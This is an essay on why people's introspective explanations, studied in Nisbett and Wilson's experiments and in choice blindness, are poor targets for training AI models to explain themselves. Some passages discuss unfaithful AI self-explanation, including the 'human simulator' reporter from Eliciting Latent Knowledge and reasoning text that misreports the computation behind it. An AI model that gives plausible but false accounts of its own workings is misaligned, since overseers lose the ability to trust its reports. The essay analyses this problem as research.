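# Limits of human introspective reports as targets for machine explanation

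## What an explanation can report, and what a model learns from it

Introspective reports are people's statements about what they feel, what they believe, or how they reached a decision. Psychologists use these reports as evidence about thinking and have long argued over how far to trust them. Machine-learning researchers collect similar material by asking people to explain the labels they give to texts and images. They use those explanations to train models to explain their own outputs, and to grade the explanations those models produce. Whether this makes sense depends on what a human explanation describes.

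A shopper picks one melon from a row of five, and a friend asks why. The answer "it was nearest my hand" is a process report, a claim about what caused the choice. The answer "it's heavy for its size, so it should be ripe" is a justification, a claim about why the choice is good, whatever caused it. The friend can check the justification by weighing the melon, but to check the process report, the friend would have to rearrange the melons and see whether the shopper reaches for the same spot.

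Everyday English uses "because" for both. "I picked it because it's heavy" may be a claim about the melon or about what led the shopper to choose it, and the shopper may not know which claim they are making. The claim about the melon can be true even if the shopper never lifted another one to compare.

The same ambiguity arises with language models, programs that generate text piece by piece and can write out reasoning before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the written steps may form a valid path to the solution without being the computation the model performed. Such text can justify the answer well while misreporting how the model reached it.

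### Terms

Introspection is learning about one's own mental states or processes in a way that an outside observer cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimum conditions: the process must yield judgements about a mind, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on now or was going on a moment ago. Noticing in a mirror that one looks angry is not introspection, because anyone else in the room could learn of the anger the same way. Working out why one ended a relationship last month is not strictly introspection either, because the decision is too far in the past.

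Confabulation is a sincere but false or ungrounded account of why one did, chose or believed something. People who act on a post-hypnotic suggestion sometimes confabulate by citing a motive of their own instead of the hypnotist's suggestion. An account can be correct but still ungrounded if the person names the right cause by luck, with no more access to it than a stranger would have.

A rationale is a reason that a person writes or highlights for a label in a dataset. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives an example from a task where people judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the first sentence, a race dog runs on a track. In the second, the dog runs around his yard. The label is "contradiction", and the rationale is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." This is a good reason for the label, but it contains no information about what the annotator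 was thinking.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. In the paper's hypothetical example, a system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer, but it actually picks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they trust the correct answers more and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

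So neither human ratings nor better human decisions can establish that an explanation is faithful. Researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem.

### Two gaps

Two gaps separate a human explanation from a true description of a model: the reporting gap, between a person's process and their report of it, and the process gap, between the person's process and the model's. Most of the famous psychology experiments concern the reporting gap, but the process gap would remain even if people introspected perfectly.

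To see this, ask someone whether 3,591 is divisible by 9. Many people use the schoolroom rule: 3 + 5 + 9 + 1 = 18, which is a multiple of 9, so yes. Suppose the person reports exactly that, and suppose the report is right in every detail. Now give the question to a program that divides 3,591 by 9, gets 399 with remainder 0, and outputs "yes". The two procedures agree on every whole number there is. But attach the person's report to the program's answer and the result is a false description of the program, which never added any digits. (It is still an excellent justification, since the digit rule does prove that 9 divides 3,591.)

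This case is also a problem for a common way of testing explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the literature and found that some tests rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Digit sums and long division are a counterexample, because they always give the same answers through different processes. An investigator would need timing data or a look inside to tell them apart.

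An explanation that is false of a person can also happen to be true of a model. Suppose a shopper chooses a melon by its position but says "I went by weight," and a sorting machine picks melons by weight. The shopper's explanation is false of the shopper but true of the machine. Accuracy about the person is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for accuracy about the model.

The process gap can also exist between any two models. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model answers "to be helpful". If inserting "secretly" before "stayed" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention that word. For a different model, the word may have no effect, and then an explanation that cites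 it is wrong, even if both models give the same answer.

### What imitation training learns

Imitation training means training a model to reproduce explanations that humans wrote. Write x for the input, y for the answer and r for the human report. Let p(r | x, y) be the probability that a person, given that input and that answer, writes r, and let q(r | x, y) be the probability that the model gives to r. Training adjusts q to minimise

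L(q) = −E[log q(r | x, y)],

where E is the average over inputs, answers and human reports. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the reports that people in fact wrote.

What is the best possible q? Fix one input and one answer, and split the loss in two:

−Σ p(r | x, y) log q(r | x, y) = −Σ p(r | x, y) log p(r | x, y) + Σ p(r | x, y) log [p(r | x, y) / q(r | x, y)],

with each sum running over all possible reports. The first term on the right is the entropy of the human reports, a measure of how much people vary in what they write. It does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. It is never negative, which follows from the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, and it is zero only when q and p agree on every report. So the optimum is

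q*(r | x, y) = p(r | x, y).

The best imitator reproduces the distribution of human reports given the input and the answer. This distribution does not depend on how the model computed its answer, so a different computation that yields the same answers would leave the training target unchanged.

Suppose that 100 people explain why they chose a certain melon, and 80 write "it was heavier" while 20 write "it was nearest". A model that gives those two reports probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of about 0.50 (using natural logarithms). If the model actually chooses by position and describes itself correctly, giving "it was nearest" a probability of 0.99 and "it was heavier" 0.01, its loss is about 3.69, so training would push it away from the true account of itself.

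Replacing the log loss with another strictly proper scoring rule would not help. Such a rule gives the best expected score only to the true distribution of the data. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes language models trained with two others, the Brier score and the spherical score. When the data are human reports, all three rules have the same optimum, which is the distribution of those reports.

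The derivation describes an ideal endpoint that real training does not reach. The network that writes the explanation is often the network that produced the answer, so some information about m might appear in the text, but this lowers the loss only if it also makes the text a better match for what people write. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe the datasets as human justifications for the true label, so when the model gets an answer wrong, there may be no human reports for that pair of x and y. The objective then leaves the explanation unconstrained in the cases where a reader would most like to know what happened.

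*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) reaches a related conclusion about questions of fact. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and an added component, the reporter, learns from human-labelled examples to answer questions about the vault. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", reports what the system has inferred about the vault. Another, the "human simulator", predicts what a person watching the camera footage would believe and gives that as its answer. The two have the same training loss if all the human labels are correct, but the simulator does better if any are wrong, because it reproduces the errors.

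The problem is worse for explanations than for the diamond. Whether the diamond is in the vault is the same fact for human and machine, but a correct report of a person's reasoning may not be correct about the model's. Wherever the two reason differently, training on even flawless human reports favours the simulator.

The imitator's explanations would be faithful if every report that people give with positive probability for x and y were also true of m. This holds if people report their own processes accurately and the model reaches y by the same process as they do, at least in the respects that the reports mention. This is a demanding condition, and it also requires people's reports to agree with one another. If 80 shoppers did choose by weight and 20 by position, all 100 reports are accurate, but a model that samples from q* will explain the same computation by weight 80% of the time and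 by position 20% of the time.

The alternative is to make the target depend on m. Cheah and colleagues do this with measured targets, which are training signals from experiments on the model itself. They point out that targets computed for one model cannot be reused for others.

### Three uses of a human explanation

Human explanations can still be good data, depending on what they are for. Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses: extra supervision to improve performance on a task, supervision for models that explain their own predictions, and a standard for judging how plausible a model's explanations are. That list follows the stages of building a system. Here it is more useful to group the uses by what the explanation is supposed to be true of: teaching the task, describing human thought, and describing the model.

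A sound justification is enough to teach the task, even if it doesn't describe how its writer reached the answer. For example, a learner can use the digit-sum rule to test for divisibility by 9 even if the person who wrote it down used a calculator.

Describing human thought is more demanding because the reporting gap now matters. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between predicting what people choose, producing a believable rationale for the choice, and explaining the choice. A model might predict which gambles people accept and add a fluent story about loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains). But the same choices may also fit risk aversion, salience, simple rules of thumb or noise. Wang argues that to explain a choice, researchers must name the structure they claim to have found and test it against rival explanations,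 for instance by changing the reference point from which people count gains and losses. On the process gap, Wang also notes that reasoning text can be faithful to the model's computation and still be wrong about the human's.

Both gaps matter when an explanation is meant to describe the model, and agreement with human explanations measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use human judgement or human-provided labels, because people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need the explanations.

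Existing collections of explanations tend to mix these purposes. Tan (2021) observes in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that reporting how one's mind reached a judgement is a different task from applying shared guidelines. People may switch between the two without noticing. They also explain to teach, to assign blame and to persuade, purposes that *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) includes in its list. A model that learns p(r | x, y) learns whatever mixture of these is in the human-written explanations it was trained on.

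### Observation or inference

The size of the reporting gap depends partly on how people form their reports, and there are two rival views of how they do so. One is that introspection is a kind of observation. The philosopher David Armstrong called it a "self-scanning process in the brain". Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple mechanism that copies a stored belief, puts "I believe that" in front of it, and stores the result as a new belief. Such a mechanism can fail, as eyesight can, but when it works, its output depends on the state it reports.

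On the rival view, people infer their own mental states much as they infer anyone else's. They notice what they did and apply a causal theory, a prior belief about what kinds of things cause what kinds of responses. The psychologist Alison Gopnik supports this with evidence that children cannot attribute a false belief to their past selves any earlier than they can attribute one to other people. Gopnik suggests that self-knowledge feels immediate because, after long practice, people no longer notice their theorising, much as a strong move looks obvious to a chess master.

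Hardly anyone applies the inference view to all self-knowledge. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have no special access to the causes of their behaviour but can know their attitudes and current sensations with near certainty. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people also infer their beliefs and desires, and can introspect only experiences such as perception and imagery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few philosophers still think people have much privileged access to the causes of their behaviour, and raises the possibility that causes were never the kind of thing introspection could reach.

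What to expect from a machine that explains itself depends on whether people observe the strategies that guide them or infer them. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that if people observe their strategies, a system able to monitor and steer its own thinking would get explainability "for free". If people infer them, such a system would have to construct a useful story about its own actions, and the story could be wrong.

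The two views also make different predictions about how well an outsider can guess the causes of a person's choices. If people observe these causes, they should name them more accurately than the outsider. If they instead apply a causal theory that everyone around them shares, the outsider should do about as well. A small advantage for the person choosing would not settle the matter, since people have also spent a lifetime watching their own behaviour. But Nisbett and Wilson reported roughly no advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people observe the causes of their choices.

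## Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on stockings and job applicants

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the source of the claim that people explain their choices no better than an outsider could. It reviews older research and reports a series of small new experiments. Nisbett and Wilson had noticed that researchers could often change people's behavior in the laboratory, but that the people could rarely say what had changed it. In one study, volunteers took a placebo that the experimenter said would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach. They then received electric shocks, which produce the same symptoms. They accepted four times as much current as people who had only the shocks to blame for their symptoms. A typical volunteer, asked why he had taken so much, said he used to build radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of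 12 recalled blaming the pill. When the experimenter explained the theory, most thought that other people might well reason that way.

Nisbett and Wilson wanted evidence from more ordinary judgements. They also wanted participants to be aware of both the possible influence and their own response, so that they could miss only the link between the two.

### Influences that people left out

Nisbett and Wilson first tried to influence shoppers with the smell of garments, which had no effect, but they noticed that the order of the garments mattered. For the stocking survey, they posed as consumer researchers, showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, and asked which was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked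 about it directly, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. A larger survey, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also found a preference for the right.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean–moon", and later answered questions such as "name a detergent", for which the expected answer was the brand "Tide". Across eight such questions, memorising the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or their mother used it, or they liked the box.

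After the experimenters suggested it, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably influenced them. To test whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of students who reported an influence with the number the cue had probably influenced. Suppose that 20 of 100 students with the cue say "Tide", against 10 of 100 without it. The cue then accounts for about 10 answers, so if 5 students report its influence, the ratio is 50%. The actual ratios for the eight target words ranged from 0, where nobody reported an influence, to 244%, where far more students reported one than the cue had probably influenced.

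The oldest experiment in the review was run by the psychologist Norman Maier in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together in as many ways as they could. One solution, which most people failed to find, was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. After several minutes, Maier would walk past and casually set a cord in motion, and people typically had the idea within 45 seconds. Some said "It just dawned on me," while a psychology professor recalled images of monkeys swinging from trees.

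When Maier pressed his subjects, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. But he had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had helped. The people who named the right hint may therefore have been picking the most plausible event they could remember, which happened to be the real cause.

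People can even report the direction of an influence backwards. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had a college instructor with a European accent record two interviews, one warm and friendly, the other cold and distant. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that these features had made them dislike him, when in fact his coldness had made them dislike the features.

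### Influences that people wrongly credited

In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Nisbett and Wilson cut a passage describing the mess in the baby's crib from some students' copies. The cut changed the average emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the passage only afterwards predicted almost exactly the effect the others reported.

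Similarly, most students who watched a documentary over the noise of a power saw said the noise had lowered their ratings, but it had not. Poor focus had no effect on ratings either, but only 27% of the students who saw the film out of focus reported one. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that these cases are open to the objection that asking about a passage or a noise hints that it ought to have mattered.

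That objection has less force against an unpublished study by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky, which Nisbett and Wilson describe. Students guessed how people had behaved on average in three experiments, some of them after learning what one randomly chosen participant had done. That single case strongly influenced the guesses about some experiments and had no influence on others, but the students reported a moderate influence every time. A general habit of agreeing with the experimenter could explain why they reported too much influence in some cases, but their reports should still have risen and fallen with the actual influence if they could observe it.

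### The job applicant

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most informative of the experiments. Female students read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied five factors: whether the file mentioned that she was attractive, that she had a superb academic record, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and that she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the student expected to meet her.

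The readers rated the applicant's likeability, intelligence, flexibility and sympathy for clients' problems. They then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. A separate group, the observers, never saw a file. They answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person.

The true effect of a factor is the average rating from readers who had that information minus the average from readers who did not. For each of the four judgements, Nisbett and Bellows could correlate three lists of five numbers: the true effects, the readers' average reports and the observers' average predictions.

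| Judgement | Readers' reports with true effects | Readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Readers' reports of what had influenced them were very accurate for intelligence and useless for the other three judgements. Observers' predictions correlated .98 with the true effects on intelligence and were about as wrong as the readers' reports on the other judgements. The readers' accuracy on intelligence is therefore no evidence that they had looked inward, since people who had never read the file could match it.

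A model that imitated these reports would describe the causes of the intelligence ratings well and the causes of the liking ratings badly. Nothing in the reports shows which descriptions are accurate, so it took the experiment to tell them apart.

### Causal theories and the observer test

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer "why" questions by judging how plausible a cause is. In their example, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, but he may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties and then checked that his six worst enemies were absent. People judge plausibility using explicit rules ("I stopped because the light changed"), unstated assumptions from their culture, and patterns they have seen in their own behaviour. If none of these helps, they look for a cause that resembles the effect.

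On this account, the theories can be sound, and errors come when people apply them to cases they don't fit. A student who says that grades affected her view of an applicant's intelligence, for example, has applied a sound theory where it holds.

This let Nisbett and Wilson predict when reports should be accurate. The real cause must come to mind when the question is asked, seem plausible, and compete with few other plausible factors that had no effect. For example, if a stranger hits you and walks off, you will correctly explain why you dislike him. Nisbett and Wilson expected mistakes where the cause was an item's place in a sequence, something that failed to happen, or a tone of voice. They also expected people to overlook small causes of large effects. People with insomnia, for example, blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked overheated rooms and irregular bedtimes. Reports should also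 become less accurate after a delay, because people forget the real cause and have only their theory to rely on.

Accurate reports should also be common wherever a culture or profession teaches explicit rules and corrects people who break them. For example, a good mechanic can say how much each symptom counts in deciding whether a car has ignition trouble, but could have said the same before seeing the car.

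Psychologists had treated a correct report as proof of awareness. Nisbett and Wilson proposed to count a report as proof only if it is more accurate than what observers can produce from a general description of the situation. This observer test is sensible for machines too. If a second system, given only the task and the answer, can write the same explanation as the first, the explanation is no evidence that the first system has information about its own workings.

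Passing the test would still not prove that someone had observed a cause, because people also know private facts about themselves. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, someone who knows that he has always hated being slapped on the back can explain his irritation better than a stranger.

### Admissions and objections

Nisbett and Wilson said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the error rates in their experiments can't be taken as error rates in daily life. Despite their professional interest in the subject, they were no better at naming causes than their participants. By their own account, most of the influences they expected had no effect, and many factors they expected to have no effect did have one.

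They also conceded that a manipulated factor might be necessary for a response without being sufficient, which matters for the word-pair study. Of the 20% who said "Tide" after learning the cue, half would have said it anyway. In the other half, "ocean–moon" could have worked only because the brand was already familiar. A student who answered "it's the best-known detergent" had named a real cause and left out another. The experiment shows that the answer was incomplete, not that it was made up.

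They also raised the possibility that some shoppers half suspected that position mattered but kept quiet to avoid looking foolish. The survey cannot rule this out, but embarrassment is a poor explanation of the *Rabbit, Run* results, since nobody looks foolish by saying that a paragraph left them unmoved. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), Adair and Spinner argued that the review was selective, that participants' guesses about what the experimenter wanted could account for the new data, and that agreement between participants and observers was a confounded test.

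The most influential early reply was Smith and Miller's *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). They objected that no report could count against Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because wrong reports were taken to show a lack of access and right ones to show a causal theory that happened to be correct. The observer test only partly answers this objection. Participants who were clearly more accurate than observers would be a problem for Nisbett and Wilson, but the two could attribute such a result to facts only the participants knew.

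Smith and Miller also argued that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that left participants unable to identify them. The researchers learned the effect of the coffee only by comparing people who had read about it with people who had not, and no participant could make that comparison because each saw only one version of the job file. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) recounts Nisbett and Lee Ross's reply that "life itself has a between design", meaning that we meet a warm instructor or a cold one, but never both versions of the same man. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a model of ordinary life, where most human explanations come from. It also gives a reason for the errors that has little to do with introspection, which is that people are answering a question about what would have happened otherwise after seeing only one version.

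Another objection was that averages can hide what individuals know about their own reactions. Suppose reading about the spilled coffee raises liking for the applicant by 2 points for half the readers and has no effect on the rest, so the average effect is +1. All the readers believe that clumsiness puts people off. But those whose liking rose have some sense that it did and report an effect of −1, while the others report −3. The average report is −2, which has the wrong sign, even though the reports correctly distinguish the readers affected by the spill from those who weren't.

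Smith and Miller reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data person by person. Readers who called a factor influential tended to give above-average ratings, and the correlations were small but significant. This is evidence that the reports contained some information specific to each reader. But it doesn't meet the observer test, because a reader who remembers giving a high rating can infer that the applicant's good points influenced it, and so could an outsider who saw the rating.

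The small number of factors is also a problem, because each correlation in the table rests on only five pairs of numbers. A correlation would have to exceed about .88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the five factors are a sample of all those that might matter, a correlation of .14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −.85 to .91. Five points are therefore too few to support Nisbett and Wilson's claim that accuracy on the three worse judgements was "literally nil". The five also aren't a random sample, since Nisbett and Wilson chose most of the combinations "with malice aforethought" to produce implausible effects. The agreement between readers and observers is better supported because it was high for all four judgements, though these share the same five factors.

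### Later experiments

The obvious remedy was to have each person make many judgements, so that researchers could measure what influenced that person. This approach dates back to the early 1980s, and MacCoun describes its first results as mixed. Morris and colleagues (2025) used it on a larger scale with choices of homes and films.

Peter White had people judge 32 fictitious individuals and report what had influenced them, either straight after each judgement or a week later. The immediate reports were more accurate on three of the traits. White took this as a sign that people had used their memory of judging, because that memory would fade over a week and a causal theory would not. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) found no support for White's result in his own data or in a new experiment with 51 students.

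Wright and Rip had 140 high-school students and their parents rank 32 imaginary colleges. Each participant then rated how desirable they found the colleges' features, and afterward predicted how other family members would rate them. The self-reports were significantly more accurate than the relatives' predictions. This is a demanding version of the observer test, since the observers had done the same task and had known the person for years. But people may do well here because they know which features they like, and Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people know their own attitudes.

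A diary study by Weiss and Brown went the other way. Women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. Their later estimates of what had affected their mood differed widely from the statistical weights, and observers gave almost identical estimates. A second team found the same. One plausible reason for the difference is that people rank colleges by weighing up listed features, whereas nobody decides to be in a bad mood on the strength of the weather. MacCoun's own experiment tested whether closer attention during the judgement would help. Participants' reports were more accurate than chance, but telling them to attend carefully or to think aloud made no significant difference. (Ericsson and Simon argued that thinking aloud gives good data when people voice only what is already in short-term memory.)

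The closest replication of the job-applicant study is Beauvois and Cambon (1997), *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*. They gave 96 business students a similar file, with three factors and four judgements, giving twelve effects to correlate instead of five. They told half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant, as a personnel director would. The other half had to memorise as many details as possible, and learned only afterwards that they would be judging her.

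In the impression group, reports correlated only .25 with the true effects, which is not significant. In the memorising group, the correlation was .97. The two groups gave much the same reports (the two sets correlated .85) but made different judgements, so the memorisers' accuracy is not evidence of greater insight into their own judgement. For instance, readers forming an impression thought better of the applicant for spilling her coffee, while memorisers were not affected by it.

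Beauvois and Cambon argue that the memorisers had formed no impression while reading, so they worked out their ratings from a causal theory when the questions came. They then used the same theory to explain the ratings, so their explanations were right. A report based on a theory can accurately describe how a person made a judgment if they used that theory to make it.

The impression group's reports also correlated .85 with the true effects in the memorising group, so their explanations described the memorising group's judgements well but their own poorly. A model trained on both the ratings and the reasons of such a group could easily learn to give explanations that don't match how it makes its judgements.

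### What caused the stocking choices

The stocking survey has attracted the most persistent criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, deny that it shows an unconscious influence. Following Smith and Miller, they argue that position was at most a distant cause of the shoppers' choices. Shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right, as Wilson and Nisbett confirmed in a fuller account of the experiment. A shopper who preferred each new pair unless it was worse than the last would end up choosing the rightmost of several identical pairs. Similarly, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one hasn't been unconsciously influenced by the day. On this view, shoppers who cited quality answered accurately, because they were comparing the pairs' quality.

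A small calculation makes the argument more plausible. Suppose a shopper has no preference for later pairs and compares each new pair with the current favourite. Because the pairs are identical, chance impressions decide, and the new pair wins half the time. The last pair then ends up as the favourite with probability 1/2, the third with 1/4, and the first two with 1/8 each. The rightmost pair is therefore four times as likely to be chosen as the leftmost, which is close to the ratio Nisbett and Wilson found. Many other rules would give the same ratio, but this one requires no attraction to the right-hand side, and the shopper compares the pairs only on quality.

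The shoppers' answer still omits the part of the procedure that settled the outcome. In a commentary published with *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a philosopher asks why, if the shoppers were following such a rule, none of them reported it. He or she suggests that the experiment invited confabulation, because there was no good reason to prefer any of four identical pairs, and so any reason a shopper offered would be wrong. Judging introspection by such a case is like judging colour vision in the dark. Introspection may work well when people do have reasons, though the philosopher admits that this would be hard to test, since the experimenter would have to know a person's real reason.

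This limits how far the stocking result generalises. Still, people who had no reason for their choice gave one when asked, and worded it as they would any other reason. Anyone collecting explanations will get such answers whenever the options are similar, and will have no easy way to identify them.

Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people explained their own actions better than observers did, and conclude that people often have real access to the causes of their behaviour. Ogilvie and Carruthers reply in *Better tests of consciousness are needed* (2014) that people may know what influenced a decision even if that knowledge was not conscious, or played no part, when they decided.

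*Telling Just What We Know*, published in the journal *Philosophy* in December 2025, argues that the sceptics have been testing the wrong thing. Introspection of a decision is directed at the deciding itself, but Nisbett and Wilson asked about the decision's psychological causes, a fallacy the article calls "equivocal targets". Under a second label, "equivocal mechanisms", it argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning or looking back. On this view, shoppers could be right about the experience of comparing stockings and settling on a pair, but wrong about why they chose the last one.

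This may well defend introspection, but not people's explanations of their choices. "Why did you choose that one?" is a question about causes, as is the question people usually put to a machine. If introspection was never meant to identify causes, then human answers to such questions come from another source, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson said.

### A training set made from the stocking survey

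Suppose a company repeats the survey with 80 shoppers and uses the results to train a model to choose stockings and explain its choices. The four identical pairs carry tags A, B, C and D, and the staff shuffle them for each shopper. The shoppers' choices match the probabilities calculated above, so 10 choose the leftmost pair, 10 the second, 20 the third and 40 the rightmost. Nobody mentions position when giving a reason. Whichever position they chose, half say "it's the sheerest", 30% say "it has the best knit" and 20% say "it has the best weave".

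A model that fits these data perfectly will choose the rightmost pair half the time, because only position predicts choice in the records. Its explanations will occur in the same proportions as the human ones, whichever pair it chose. If the pairs lie in the order A, B, C, D, it picks D with probability 1/2, and its most likely explanation is that D is the sheerest. If the same stockings are laid out in reverse order, its probability of picking D falls to 1/8. It now favours A, and its most likely explanation is that A is the sheerest.

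The explanation is false as a process report, since sheerness played no part in the model's choice. It is also false as a justification, because the pairs are equally sheer. The training data contain no differences in sheerness, so the model could not have learned from them to respond to sheerness. If a sheerer pair replaced one of the four at a random position and the model kept choosing by position, it would pick the sheerer pair a quarter of the time, and would be wrong three out of four times when it said "it's the sheerest".

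If the staff had not shuffled the tags, D would always have been on the right. One model might then learn to choose D and another to choose the rightmost pair. They would have the same training loss and give the same reasons, and only rearranging the pairs would show that they choose differently.

A language model that had read about the 1977 survey might say that it chose a pair of stockings because that pair was on the right. The explanation would be true, but it would fail the observer test if the model had merely recalled what people tend to do in such surveys, because anyone who had read the same article could give the same explanation.

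The company couldn't repair the data by rewriting the reasons of all 40 shoppers who chose the rightmost pair as "because it was on the right". If all four positions were equally popular, 20 of the 80 shoppers would still have chosen that pair, and the survey doesn't show which of the 40 they are. To find out, the staff would need a shopper to make the same choice again, with the pairs in a different order and no memory of the first attempt. They can run this test on the model as many times as they like.

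## Choice blindness, from photographs of faces to ratings of AI answers

The 1977 experiments showed that groups of people had misjudged what influenced them, but could rarely prove that a particular person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to do this by letting people make a choice and then secretly switching what they had chosen.

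The experimenter showed participants photographs of two women and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, a card showing the other woman was hidden behind each photograph. Once the participant had pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen one across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant picked up the card, which showed the woman they had rejected, and explained why they had chosen her.

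Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, three of them with swaps. The researchers excluded two people who had seen how the trick worked, and the rest noticed 46 of their 354 swaps (13%) at the time. In an interview afterwards, the experimenter first asked whether anything had seemed odd, later explained the trick, and finally let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped faces. Even counting people who also picked some wrong faces, detection rose to no more than 26%. People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. In an earlier computer version with men's faces, eye-tracking confirmed that participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, but they missed 63% of the swaps.

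Johansson and Hall's team named this effect choice blindness. Some of the reasons participants gave fitted only the face on the card. In the paper's example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman said they chose the woman on the card for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the face they had originally chosen, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile.

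In the dark-hair example, nobody knows why the participant preferred the blonde woman, but dark hair can't have been the reason. The method therefore lets the experimenter reject one person's explanation on a single trial, without a theory of what did cause the choice. The experimenter can be certain only when the explanation cites a feature that the chosen face lacked. A participant who says "She has nice eyes" while looking at the wrong woman might still be giving the true reason for the original choice.

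A swap also gives people false evidence about what they chose. Reasons they observed should conflict with the card, as the remark about the smile did, while reasons they inferred should fit it. The experiment produced both kinds. Reasons that fit only the card fail the observer test, because a stranger who saw the card and believed it showed the participant's choice could have given the same ones.

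### Reasons for real and swapped choices

The participants also gave reasons for three choices that nobody had tampered with. Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found the reasons for real and swapped choices equally emotional, specific and certain. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, then looked for subtler differences in new interviews with 80 people. After removing detected swaps and unusable recordings, they had 228 reasons for real choices and 163 for swapped ones. Some participants simply answered the question, averaging about 20 words. The experimenter encouraged others to keep talking for up to a minute, and they averaged 97.

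The researchers compared the two sets on more than 30 measures. They counted hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps", pauses, laughter, and the pronoun patterns that other researchers had linked to lying. They also measured vocabulary and used a statistical method that compares the meanings of texts based on which words tend to occur together. In the longer answers, reasons for real choices had slightly more nouns and slightly more positive adjectives. These were the only two differences significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two in 30 tests. Neither appeared in the 2005 interviews, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

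The word counts that showed no differences here did show more than 20 between men's and women's answers, so they were not too crude to pick up real differences. A small difference could still exist that several hundred short interviews were too few to reveal.

The similarity could arise because people construct their reasons on the spot in both cases, or because they report their original reasons in both. Johansson and colleagues call the second explanation strained, because the reasons often matched the swapped card so well. For example, one participant who had chosen a dark-haired woman claimed to love blondes. They conclude only that reports about some decisions are sometimes confabulation, not that all introspection is.

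### Politeness and weak preferences

In a commentary published with the 2006 paper, the neuroscientists James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised two objections. Participants might have suspected a swap but been unwilling to tell the experimenter. They might also have cared little which face was more attractive, and so found it easier to make up a reason than to accept that their choice had gone wrong. Moore and Haggard suggested testing moral decisions instead.

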